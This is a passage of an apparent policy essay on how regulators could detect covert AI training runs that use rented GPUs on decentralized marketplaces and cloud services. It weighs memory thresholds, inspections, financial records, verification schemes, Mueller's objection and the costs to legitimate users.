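
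**Memory limits.** The proposed treaty would require registration of any group of chips faster than 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site below that limit can use them to train a larger model. Rahman would therefore also require registration of any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half and require five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. On a marketplace, the provider would have to register, so the rule would not identify the renter.

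**Inspections.** The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites at short notice 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Rahman argues that inspecting even one training site could expose the rest, though authorities should inspect all the suspected sites at the same time because a training run can continue after losing a few. Rented machines may be easier to inspect, since a provider who is not part of the scheme has little reason to refuse. But inspecting providers in ten countries would require all ten governments to cooperate.

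Rahman also calls financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to finding distributed training. This argument is based on hardware purchases, which Rahman prices at $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. A renter uses chips that the providers bought, perhaps years earlier and for ordinary reasons, so investigators have no suspicious order to find. The rent is also large, at about $3 million, $47 million and $800 million for the three runs, but it would appear in exchange withdrawals, leases and marketplace bills. Rahman's conclusion may still hold for renters, but only if investigators can get and connect those records.

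Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend six separate sources of evidence, so that the system would still work if one failed. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around the technical sources until much more research is done, but that the other three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Their plan is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, a category that includes the 6,600-chip run but not the 440-chip one.

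### What honest users would lose

Small customers use these marketplaces because they are cheap and require little information. Wu sees a benefit for researchers and institutions in poorer countries that the GPU shortage has shut out of AI. However, most of the machines are in rich countries, and slow connections make them less useful elsewhere. Identity checks on everyone would hurt these customers most, because some lack suitable documents and others have good reasons not to want a foreign company to hold their passport.

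A high threshold avoids most of this harm. A student who rents eight H100s for a month uses 5,760 GPU-hours, about 2% of the proposed threshold. Customers above the threshold spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and businesses of that size usually identify themselves to banks and landlords already. But governments can lower thresholds later, and they could then use a system built to identify 37 customers to identify every customer.

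Strict rules could also move customers to less strict platforms. Aethir already advertises its network as a way for companies to avoid depending on clouds subject to export controls, and promises "geopolitical neutrality". If only American and European marketplaces checked large renters, the covert ones might leave, and investigators would lose the records they have now. The shortage of data-centre chips limits this movement. A renter who needs 440 H100s can only go where that many are available, so rules in the few countries with most of the chips would cover much of the market.

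A more basic objection is that decentralized training may be worth protecting. Kryś and colleagues describe collectively owned models as a possible counterweight to the few companies that dominate AI. These projects could also use private data, such as car or medical records, without the owners handing it to a central company. Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if these models stay well behind the leading ones and society develops adequate defences.

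The threshold proposed here would not affect most volunteer projects, because their members contribute machines instead of renting them to one customer. A project that did rent machines would have to give its name, which it normally publishes anyway. The risk to openness would come from broader measures, such as a registry that let one government switch chips off. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

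### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, not a separate technology that governments can regulate by itself. It depends on chips, networks, data and software that people use for everything else, so governments would have to control all four to control AI. According to an abstract in The Living Library's *It's Just Distributed Computing*, governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". Mueller believes that proposals of this kind are either unworkable or require an extraordinary centralization of power, at the expense of free expression and competition. Mueller prefers to regulate particular uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan.

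The measures above partly support this argument. Checks at marketplace companies don't cover Akash's program, so the next step is to impose a duty on providers. Some providers are abroad, so the steps after that are a registry of chips and then a way to stop unregistered chips from working. A government that insisted on closing every gap could end up supervising a great deal of ordinary computing.

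Supporters of controls on computing reply that they don't need to supervise all of it. Training a large model takes far more chips than almost any other activity, and an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that this makes it possible to see who is doing it, for example through identity checks and monitoring at cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that, as with nuclear inspections, it may be enough for cheating to leave signs, even if the system can't prevent it. Regulating uses, as Mueller proposes, would do little about a model that its developer conceals, because nobody else would know there is a use to regulate.

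Mueller's objection seems weak against a rule that affects a few dozen large customers, but it will become stronger if training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous model needed only a tenth as much computing as it does today, the threshold would have to fall from 250,000 GPU-hours to 25,000 to give the same warning. The rule would then cover anyone who rented three H100s for a year, which many small companies do.

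### Marketplaces or ordinary cloud contracts?

Much more computing is available through ordinary cloud contracts than through the marketplaces. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports suggesting that China rents at least 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely, which could increase its access to advanced AI computing by at least 60% in 2026. That is roughly 90 times the marketplaces' capacity, which a generous count puts at 7,500 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import chips. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) argues that the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud access in some way if it wants to keep China from the most advanced AI.

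These comparisons concern China, but the same difference in scale applies to covert developers anywhere. For training runs near the EU threshold, cloud companies and brokers are the more likely suppliers, so most of the effort should focus on them.

According to IAPS, the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who rent the machines themselves, but not those who train a model through a service that manages the machines for them. IAPS wants Congress to cover those services too. Even with that change, the bill would not apply to a British or American company that hid a training run from its own government.

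A reporting threshold could also cover those companies if it applied to every large rental, however the customer paid. Customers would then not gain a reason to switch between cryptocurrency and ordinary contracts. The rule would burden many more businesses than one for marketplaces alone. Voltage Park, the small cloud company with 24,000 H100s, could have up to 840 customers above 250,000 GPU-hours a year. But ordinary cloud companies normally know their large customers' names already, so most of the new work would be reporting.

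For a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the marketplaces deserve more attention than their size suggests, because an order for a few hundred H100s would be very conspicuous on Akash but unremarkable at a large cloud company. Monitoring Akash's ledger would cost perhaps one or two salaries, and an authority could start before any new law passes.
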